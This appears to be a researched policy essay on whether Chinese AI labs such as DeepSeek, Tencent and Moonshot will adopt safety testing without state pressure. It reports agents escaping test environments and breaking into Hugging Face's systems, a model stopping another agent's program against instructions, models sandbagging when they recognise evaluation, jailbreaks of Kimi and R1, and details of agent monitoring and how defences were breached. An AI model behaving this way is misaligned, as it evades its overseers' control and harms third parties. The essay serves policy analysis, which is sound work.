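# Will Chinese AI labs adopt comparable safeguards and safety testing without government pressure?

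## What is being asked: the labs, the safeguards and the kinds of pressure

A handful of Chinese companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability in the world at the time. Their capability lag, the time by which a lab's best model trails the world's best on a stated measure, is usually a matter of months. As models in both countries have learned to write software, find security holes and answer expert questions in biology, the leading US developers have developed practices for testing their models before release and limiting the harm they can do. Would the Chinese companies do the same, and as thoroughly, without government pressure? People who follow the subject closely disagree, partly because they mean different things by "the same" and "government pressure". Much of the evidence comes from the second half of 2026, when individual labs'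 practices changed from month to month, so a claim about any lab needs a date.

### The labs

Most of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters (weights) so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that describes itself as a research team "adhering to an open-source approach", publishes the weights of its language models and sells access to the versions it hosts. Alibaba, whose main businesses are e-commerce and cloud computing, makes the Qwen models and publishes the weights of many of them. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat and a large games business, makes the Hunyuan models and has published the weights of several. ByteDance, which earns most of its money from advertising on its video apps, makes the Doubao models and keeps its leading ones closed. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала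 быть открытой?* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that he saw no benefit in keeping leading models closed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and sells subscriptions and developer access. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University. It publishes the weights of its GLM models and sells to businesses and developers. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language, speech and video models, publishes the weights of its main language models, and earns money from consumer apps and developer fees.

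For the start-ups, openness is also a way of finding customers. Inc. Russia attributes much of DeepSeek's popularity to the licence of its R1 model of January 2025, which let companies run the model in their own data centres and let cloud providers resell it. Downloads may not bring lasting income, however. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) calls the long-term viability of these business strategies uncertain, and adds that Chinese government support has played a substantial role in the growth of open weights, with no guarantee that it will continue. A start-up that withholds a model's weights gives up a way of finding customers. Alibaba and Tencent can presumably delay a release more easily because they have income from other products.

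### What "comparable" would mean

A misuse safeguard stops people from using a model to do harm. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, screen what users send to a hosted service, or train models to refuse dangerous requests. A misalignment safeguard is meant to keep the model itself from acting against its developer's or user's intentions. For instance, developers can monitor agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) or limit their permissions. The worst outcome of misalignment is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

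Open weights complicate the comparison. A service-level filter runs on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. They can also retrain the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse methods for making a published model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge; filtering the original training data seems to hold up better. DeepSeek has acknowledged the problem. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, it will turn off the service-level filters when it tests any model whose weights it plans to publish, as Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Approval to offer a model on the website does not cover releasing its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

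So a Chinese lab could copy all of a US developer's safeguards and still leave more risk in the world, because the American models in question mostly stay on their makers' servers. Its model could also be weaker and need less protection. "Comparable" is best read as protection in proportion to what the model can do and how the lab releases it. This breaks down into parts that an outsider can try to check.

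| Part | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Before release, does the lab test whether the model could give serious help with cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or other large-scale harm? |
| Published results | Does it report methods and scores in enough detail for others to judge them? |
| Safety framework | Does it have a published policy on which risks it tests for, what result triggers which safeguard, and when it will not release? |
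| Misuse safeguards | How often do determined attackers get past them, on the hosted service and on downloaded weights? |
| Misalignment safeguards | Does it monitor and confine its agents, including models that only its own staff use? |
| Outside evaluation | Does a body other than the developer design and run safety tests, and with what access? |
| Willingness to delay or stop | Has it held back a model or paused training on safety grounds? |

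Testing and publishing need separate rows because outsiders easily confuse them. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation mentioned no safety tests before release, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run some without reporting them. That caution was reasonable, because three months earlier DIGITIMES had relayed a South China Morning Post report, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it. Nobody outside the company seems to know the evaluation's scope. The disclosure rate among Chinese labs is low, at 3.6 per cent of 857 models in a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This is good evidence that the labs publish little, but much weaker evidence that they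 test little.

A published test result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in use if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives, as one example of its lowest tier of loss-of-control risk, a model that can recognise, if prompted, that it is being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to.

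### What the leading US developers do

The same document gives a fair idea of how a US lab tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of several risks. In cyber offence, a first-tier model gives help equivalent to public sources or assists attacks by known methods, while one way to reach the third tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human involvement. In biology and chemistry, a second-tier model can help people with only basic training create known threats. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when its tests could not rule that out. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Testing for loss of control is much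 less settled. OpenAI calls its tiers for that risk exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves.

Safety frameworks became common after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary industry commitments. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the frameworks are meant to get companies to name worrying capabilities in advance and plan what they will do if a model reaches them. Twelve companies then published frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored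 54 per cent. The scores cover what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The frameworks used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" even for decisions as large as pausing development, and their mitigations for loss of control were mostly research plans.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let their standards fall together. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, though OpenAI promised to do so cautiously and in public. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate; according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two best-known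 American labs have therefore reserved in writing the freedom not to restrain themselves while a competitor does not, which is the same behavior that skeptics expect from Chinese labs.

These companies layer their safeguards against misuse, training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding filters and monitoring around it. Some attacks still get through. In one common attack, which hides instructions in the material a model reads, Bengio and colleagues estimate that an attacker who gets ten tries succeeds about half the time.

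The record on misalignment is worse, or at least more public. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then admitted three similar incidents, and Meta and China's Moonshot disclosed similar ones, according to La Nación's *OpenAI paraliza el entrenamiento de su IA más avanzada tras la “rebelión* (2026). OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had been monitoring what it considered its riskiest work, but not every run in which a model used tools. Its new system inspects the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the run.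 The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a real burden for a lab short of chips.

By November, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet and extended monitoring to every internal use of a frontier model with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When it had its own agents attack the new defences, they found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet, though OpenAI says it found no trivial way for them to do so while evading the monitors. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

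Outside evaluation has deepened since the summer. OpenAI signed agreements that give four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic agreed in October to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Britain and the United States also have state institutes able to test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the main job of China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was to represent China abroad, and that it did not appear to be set up to test models. A Chinese lab that wanted the same scrutiny in mid-2025 would have needed another evaluator.

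Until August 2026, there was little evidence that American labs were willing to stop. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It paused again for eleven days in September after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. It has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’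 on AI*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. In the post announcing this wait, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. He said no incident had prompted the training delay.

Most of this comes from the companies' own accounts, and the pauses were short, but the benchmark changed a lot in five months. The monitoring OpenAI used in June 2026 failed in July, so a Chinese lab that had copied it faithfully would have had the same flaws.

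### Whose pressure, and when

The American labs are under government pressure, so they are not an example of labs acting without it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and what it counts as dozens of others, and OpenAI has linked its new outside evaluations to promises it made in an accord with the White House, as ITPro reports. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety policies in 2023, before the Californian law or the European code existed, but nobody can say how much of what they do in late 2026 would continue without the laws, the lawsuit and the accord.

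Government pressure on Chinese labs can be domestic or foreign. Domestic pressure includes laws, standards, draft rules and informal signals from the Chinese authorities. Foreign pressure includes other governments' laws, market restrictions and diplomacy that affect Chinese labs, such as the EU's rules for companies that offer models in Europe and American export controls on advanced chips. Both can affect the same lab for different reasons. For example, Transformer argued that DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing strengthened the case for chip controls. That argument would give a Chinese lab a motive to publish test results even if the Chinese government had no interest in them.

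A rule that a lab expects can compel it, just as one in force can, and a company may adopt a safeguard early to shape the coming rule or to persuade officials that no rule is needed. China's existing rules have mostly concerned online services offered to the public at home. In September 2026, however, a state standards committee published a governance framework warning of models that evade their safeguards and resist shutdown. A lab that began testing for such behaviour in October might have been following the framework, anticipating a binding rule, or reacting to that summer's incidents, which had alarmed others too.

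Pressure can also come from outside government, since researchers, customers, investors and journalists can all embarrass a company into acting. Moonshot opened a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint. A safeguard that a lab adopts in response to such pressure counts here as one adopted without government pressure.

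"Absent pressure" is a counterfactual, because no leading Chinese lab has operated without having to consider the state. One can only infer what a lab would do from indirect signs, such as whether a safeguard came before the rule that might explain it, whether it exceeds what the rule requires, and whether labs under the same rules behave differently. These signs are often ambiguous. For example, DeepSeek's December policy names four risks (cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control), which are nearly the same four as in the framework OpenAI wrote for California and Brussels. DeepSeek attributes its red lines mainly to expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, but it may have had European law in mind, borrowed from its competitors, or both.

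The field is divided among three views. The first is that competition with US labs and with each other will keep Chinese labs from adopting costly safeguards that nobody requires. The second is that the labs have their own reasons to adopt safeguards, such as customers' trust and fear of what their own AI agents might do. The third is that the Chinese government will decide, and the labs will do roughly what it demands or signals, regardless of their own preferences.

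## The view that competition will stop Chinese labs from doing it unprompted

The best-known advocates of the first view work for Anthropic, an American competitor of the Chinese labs. Jack Clark (2025), one of its co-founders, testified to the US House of Representatives that models from companies like DeepSeek "exhibit the same risks, but without the interventions" that Anthropic and others apply. The main intervention he could find made the models conform to Communist Party doctrine.

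*2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster and skip prudent testing. It also argues that governments will hesitate to stop them for fear of falling behind. In September 2026, President Trump gave much the same reason for opposing a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in Chinese labs now worry about safety, but says this has not led to practices comparable to those in the US.

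Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is blunter. *We Must Pace the Frontier* warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", which could affect any company. It also flatly predicts that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, quotes the passage containing this prediction and complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. The complaint applies to the quoted sentence too, since it doesn't explain why the pressures that made American labs careful would not affect Chinese labs.

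Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. After the essay appeared, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open models (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* more broadly accuses American AI companies of promoting the idea of a race with China because it benefits them. The argument could still be right, but it would be stronger with support from people who have less to gain.

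*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) provides some of that support. It is a set of reports published by the Asia Society, most of them by visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. One visitor, Alvin Wang Graylin, favours more engagement with China and doubts that tighter chip controls would achieve much. But he found that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own.

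### What a lab weighs before a release

A lab that tests a model for another month has to pay for the tests and give up a month of sales or attention. In return, it lowers the chance of some harm, though a purely commercial lab would count only the harm to itself. Competition can affect each part of this calculation.

Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay for video generation, but that text models and general assistants earn little in China and most revenue growth comes from abroad. Abroad, the labs compete largely on price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, many users have moved from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that sells on price has a reason to avoid safeguards that add to the cost of every query, such as a second model that reads each request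 and answer. A lab pays for pre-release tests only once per model and can spread that cost over everything it sells, so price competition should weaken filters and monitoring more than testing.

Thin revenue is also a better explanation for Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai than for other labs. Alibaba and Tencent can draw on other income. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Its valuation rests on its standing as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will underwrite it.

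Few public figures show how much the safeguards would cost. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is a large running cost, but it is a poor guide to the price of a round of biology or cyber tests before a release. Other parts of the American benchmark require almost no computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that one of the main demands in California's and New York's AI safety bills is that the biggest developers disclose the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. A lab of any size could afford to publish such a document, or a safety framework, so cost is a poor excuse for not doing so.

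Computing power is a more serious constraint. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups have less computing power and far less access to capital than their American competitors, so they have had to look for efficiency in algorithms and engineering. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that Chinese labs still trained their frontier models mostly on Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners outside China.

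This affects testing because a test consists mostly of running the model, often many times, on chips that could otherwise be answering customers or training the next version. Huawei links thousands of chips to make up for their weakness, but Graylin judges that this speeds up training much more than it lowers the cost of running a model. Engineers are scarce too, and some who could be building tests are adapting models to Chinese chips.

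Labs that release open weights have more to lose from delay. A lab that gives its model away wins users by having the best free model at the time, and it may not hold that position for long. Moonshot and Z.ai announced Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 just before the Shanghai conference, where Xi Jinping gave the opening speech. With another month of testing, either company would have missed the chance to announce its model before the conference.

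Restrictions can also drive users away. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society's reports, recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a proprietary American model refused to help with the defence, so the defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. This was excellent publicity for Z.ai, and a competitor might conclude that models which refuse less will sell better. But the American company lost that business because its safeguard could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and testing the model for dangerous capabilities would not have driven anyone away.

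Chinese labs are also less committed to openness than they appear. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and they said Alibaba had withheld certain models for business reasons. If more labs follow ByteDance and only sell access to their best models, they will keep their service-level filters and the ability to withdraw a model, whether or not they care about safety. Anthropic thought in May 2026 that Chinese labs were moving this way, though DeepSeek's founder has since rejected the idea.

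### Safety as compliance

Graylin's finding about attitudes matters more to the first view than any single cost. A lab that regards safety as compliance will release a model once it passes the required checks, and nobody at the company has the job of asking for more. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Chemical and biological misuse received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities. Developers followed the existing rules and already found them burdensome.

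Those rules require Chinese labs to filter their training data and test their models extensively for forbidden political content before they offer a service to the public. The labs do this despite the competition, chip shortage and low prices that are supposed to rule out other tests, so they can afford a good deal of testing when somebody insists on it. This supports the claim that labs neglect what nobody demands and weakens the claim that competition leaves them unable to pay for testing.

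The finding may not be reliable, because it rests on conversations with unnamed people at one conference. The conference took place in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, before most labs had time to react, and DeepSeek's risk policy came five months later. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He heard more discussion of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control than a year earlier, and was impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institution that builds models and treats their safety as an engineering problem at every stage of development.

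The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin was describing companies, whereas most of Triolo's examples are research institutes and standards bodies. Triolo also notes that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. China evidently has people who know how to run these tests, but in July 2026 the companies did not seem to feel much need for such testing.

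### Harm to other people

If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, and the developer may suffer none. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it unless a law or a lawsuit makes them pay.

Open weights make the problem worse in two ways. Amodei argued in July 2026 that a developer cannot recall an open model after publishing it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He also said that AI companies know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological attacks with closed models. A lab that publishes its weights gets no such data from copies on other people's machines, so it may never hear of the harm they do, and it bears little of that harm itself. The Decoder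 adds that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business from cheaper ones.

The same externality exists in the United States. Most victims of a biological weapon made with Claude would not be Anthropic's customers, yet Anthropic tests for that risk. The difference is that an American developer with a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off the user, and Californian officials can take the developer to court. A Chinese lab that relies on foreign sales would also lose something if investigators traced a disaster to its model, although it might reasonably think this unlikely in any given year.

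### Do chip controls reduce safety testing?

Several of the people Graylin met in Shanghai said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power, because a lab short of resources is more likely to cut corners. By their argument, Washington is partly responsible for the neglect of safety that American companies complain about.

This view has some merit. When chips are scarce, every hour of testing displaces more valuable work, and a lab under pressure will cut whatever its customers are least likely to miss. Long tests of agents would be an obvious thing to cut, because the agents have to attempt many tasks many times.

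But the controls only limit how many chips a lab has, and the lab decides how to divide them. If it puts nearly all of them into training and serving and almost none into dangerous-capability tests, that reflects its priorities, and a larger supply need not change them. The labs already find the resources for content testing, and they could have published safety frameworks without using any chips. DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, while chips were still scarce. Graylin's two findings are also hard to reconcile, because a lab that sees safety as compliance would probably use extra chips to train a bigger model.

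The people making this argument also had an interest in it. Export controls and blacklists were their main grievance against the United States, and their most frequent request was to remove companies from the blacklists. Their interest is no worse than Anthropic's interest in the opposite policy and calls for the same caution.

Triolo expected Chinese developers to have more domestic chip clusters by the end of 2026, and better access to Nvidia hardware abroad. If a shortage of chips was holding back their safety testing, they should test more as the chips arrive, even where no rule requires it. This may provide a rough check, but new Chinese rules and the shock of the summer's incidents are also pushing labs to test more, so it will be hard to tell what caused any increase.

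Anthropic supports the controls because it wants the United States and its allies to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says this lead would make it easier to influence AI safety in China and would avoid a neck-and-neck race, which discourages testing everywhere. This argument depends little on how much Chinese labs test. The controls could therefore reduce testing in China somewhat and still give American labs more time for theirs. Whether that tradeoff is good depends partly on how dangerous the open Chinese models become in the meantime.

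Others doubt that the controls encourage any restraint. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach is disrupting progress towards a global framework for AI safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* cites a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the country behind, however few chips it has, keeps racing at full speed until it comes to fear a catastrophe more. The article criticizes Amodei's essay for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

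### The American comparison

American labs test their models even though they compete fiercely with each other. This is the most obvious objection to the first view, but it is weaker than it looks, because their leaders have also used competition as an excuse. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that his industry could not slow down because it had "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). In September he called for a slowdown, though he accepted that American companies could slow only as much as their lead over China allowed. In November his company postponed a training run.

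The competition had not eased in those ten months. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A lab's estimate of the danger can evidently change what it does even when its competitors are as close as ever. This possibility is often missing from the first view, which treats the lab's incentives as fixed.

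Amodei (2026) also argues, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that competition can improve safety through a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". His evidence is his own experience, and he is not a neutral judge of it. Safety frameworks spread only after the Seoul commitments, so competition for recruits cannot be the only cause.

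If he is right about this mechanism, his prediction about China is harder to defend. Chinese researchers choose between employers too, and according to Anthropic's own paper, more of them are worried about safety. He would need to explain why a race to the top would work in San Francisco but fail in Beijing or Hangzhou.

Lack of money is probably the main reason competition would stop Chinese labs from adopting safeguards unprompted. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares at an expected value of more than two trillion dollars. A company that valuable can postpone a training run and recover. A Chinese start-up that earns little at home and has to rent its best chips abroad would be taking a much larger risk. Chinese labs are also behind, and Amodei concedes that the race to the top works less well for a company that is not in the lead. ChinaTalk's *If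 US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind US labs.

These differences mainly affect how long a lab is willing to delay a release. Even the rich American labs have paused only briefly, and a Chinese start-up is unlikely to hold back a finished model for longer than they do without government pressure. Competition is a much weaker reason to skip testing altogether or to withhold the results.

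## The view that Chinese labs will adopt safeguards for their own reasons

In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and fourteen other Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments that closely resembled the Seoul commitments of that May. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, took this as a sign that leading developers in China and the United States were quietly coming to agree on the need for safeguards. He hoped companies could settle on common practices while their governments were still failing to, though he did not think this could replace regulation. He also noted that the alliance behind the Chinese commitments takes guidance from the industry ministry. This makes the pledges a poor example of companies acting on their own, but the idea of convergence does not depend on them.

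On this view, Chinese labs neglected safeguards while their models were too weak to do much damage, and will adopt them as the models get stronger, because a dangerous model is a problem for the company that made it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes an "organic diffusion of best practices" through Chinese institutions, even without a global agreement.

Some lab scientists now talk this way too. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* also quotes him as saying that every company releasing open models needs to be serious about safety. Days before Yao spoke, Tencent had released its Hy4 model after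 removing material on hacking from the training data.

The labs have several possible motives for doing this, and they lead to quite different safeguards.

### Customers and investors

Chinese labs depend on foreign customers for most of their revenue growth, and a business that gives an agent access to its files or accounts needs to know that the agent will follow instructions. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Beijing model-testing company Fangcun AI, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that independent tests help companies understand the risks before they deploy an AI system. When Fangcun tested a DeepSeek model in October 2026, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Anyone running several agents on one server would want DeepSeek to fix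 that.

Customers will therefore probably push labs towards agents that obey, respect permissions and ignore instructions planted by outsiders. They have little reason to pay for tests of biological risk, because a pathogen that a stranger made with the model would endanger them no more than anyone else. They also cannot see how a lab supervises the agents that its own staff use, so they can hardly reward it for doing it well.

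Many customers don't seem to ask for much safety, even where their own interests are at stake. In February 2025, the trade magazine Capacity reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 and that the model had blocked none of them. Australia had just banned the DeepSeek app from government devices, but it did so out of fear for national security, and training the model to refuse more requests would probably not have lifted the ban. In the week after its release in October 2026, the DeepSeek model that Fangcun tested was still the most used on OpenRouter, a platform where developers compare and access models. Those developers presumably cared more about price and performance.

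European customers may be more demanding about safety because of the EU's AI Act. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety analysis for its most capable models. Organisations subject to the Act may therefore have to run their own tests before they use the downloaded weights for high-risk purposes. A lab that published its results could save them some of this work and might win their business. But much of this demand comes from the Act and would shrink without it.

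Keeping weights private is a safeguard that could also increase a lab's revenue. Inc. Russia suggests that if DeepSeek stopped publishing its strongest models, business customers would depend more on its cloud service. Customers that must keep their data on their own machines could still switch to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. This limits what any lab would gain by being the first to stop publishing, though less so if several labs stopped at about the same time. A lab could also keep its weights private for this reason without doing any safety testing.

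Investors are a weaker influence so far. The Information reported in January 2026 that two Chinese developers of language models had gone public since December. A listed company's shareholders could suffer from an AI disaster, so it has some reason to document its tests. But the shares visibly moved in response to competition. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, shares in MiniMax and in Knowledge Atlas, the listed company behind Z.ai, fell by more than 9 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). A similar fall after a bad safety result would be much better evidence that shareholders want testing. They would probably welcome a safety framework, because it reassures lawyers, but object to delaying a flagship model by two months.

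Outside investors could not insist on safeguards or safety testing at DeepSeek, where the opinion of the founder, Liang Wenfeng, on the risks matters far more than theirs. He still owns 67.4 per cent of the company after a funding round that valued it at about $86 billion, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

Reputation abroad affects some business decisions. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese start-ups planning to expand abroad often resist selling shares to the state because they know state ownership can count against them in other countries. A company willing to turn down government money for that reason might also pay for a credible safety test.

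### Fear of an incident

In October 2026, Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud business had sought information from Amap, a service owned by Alibaba. Tencent said its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. It also promised stronger monitoring and tighter control of its agents' internet access, Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

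Customers have no reason to pay for safeguards that keep a lab's agents out of other companies' systems. But a lab whose agents stray into a competitor's systems faces embarrassment and possibly a legal dispute, and it could just as easily be the victim next time. Fear of such incidents should therefore lead labs to confine and monitor their agents even when no product is involved. One promise from Tencent doesn't show how thoroughly it will do this, and outsiders cannot easily check.

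Publicity about misuse can also give a lab a reason to make its models less useful to hackers. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. Such publicity depends on somebody tracing the attack to the model, which is harder when hackers run it from downloaded weights.

Learning from incidents is least useful for biological weapons. Labs can learn from the many small failures that cyberattacks and runaway agents produce, but the first serious biological incident might kill a great many people, so waiting for one before testing for this risk would be too late.

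### What researchers believe

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that concern about catastrophic AI risks gathered momentum in China's elite technical community before it gained some traction among senior policymakers. This makes it harder to dismiss these scientists as repeating what officials wanted to hear. It's less clear how many of them worked for the companies that build the leading models.

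Some of these scientists have close ties abroad. Singer and colleagues describe the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association as influential experts who already had strong government and international connections. One is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao Shunyu graduated from the Tsinghua programme named after Andrew Yao, took a doctorate at Princeton and joined OpenAI in 2024, where he worked on agents. *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (Yu, 2026) reports that he now works in the office of Tencent's chief executive and president. Someone with this career knows how an American lab tests its models and is senior enough to argue for doing the same.

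Testing for biological risks is most likely to come from personal conviction, because customers and small incidents give labs little reason to do it. Yao thinks biological risks will be harder to manage than cyber risks because helpful knowledge is harder to separate from harmful knowledge. Tencent has set its own threshold for high biological risk and says that Hy4 is well below it. It has also presented a report with Huawei and Alibaba warning that AI's ability to design pathogens poses a high risk to public health, according to Inc. Russia. Tencent also has commercial reasons to worry, since it plans autonomous laboratories in which AI systems would run experiments from start to finish.

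But convictions can also work against safeguards. Yao favours a mix of open and closed models, partly because open ones help defenders, and Liang prefers openness even for leading models. Either could be right, but a lab that shares these beliefs will publish weights in cases where Anthropic would refuse. Researchers also rarely control release dates.

### Copying methods and buying tests

Labs that want to test their models can now use existing tests. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory used it in 2025, AI Frontiers reports. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas of risk, including cyber offence, biology and chemistry, deception, and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. It built on a framework the laboratory had written with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy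 in Beijing. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 refers to the red lines in the second version of that framework, according to ChinaTechNews. Methods from abroad thus seem to have influenced DeepSeek's policy through two Chinese institutions, about a year and a half after the laboratory first used them.

Software, lists of risks and the outline of a safety framework cost the least to copy. Removing hacking material from the training data is also fairly cheap, and the effect remains when people download the weights. Li called it "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not a perfect one. These advantages probably help explain why Tencent chose this safeguard. Constantly monitoring agents is expensive even if a lab gets the design for free. Copying a safety test also doesn't make a lab willing to hold back a model that fails it.

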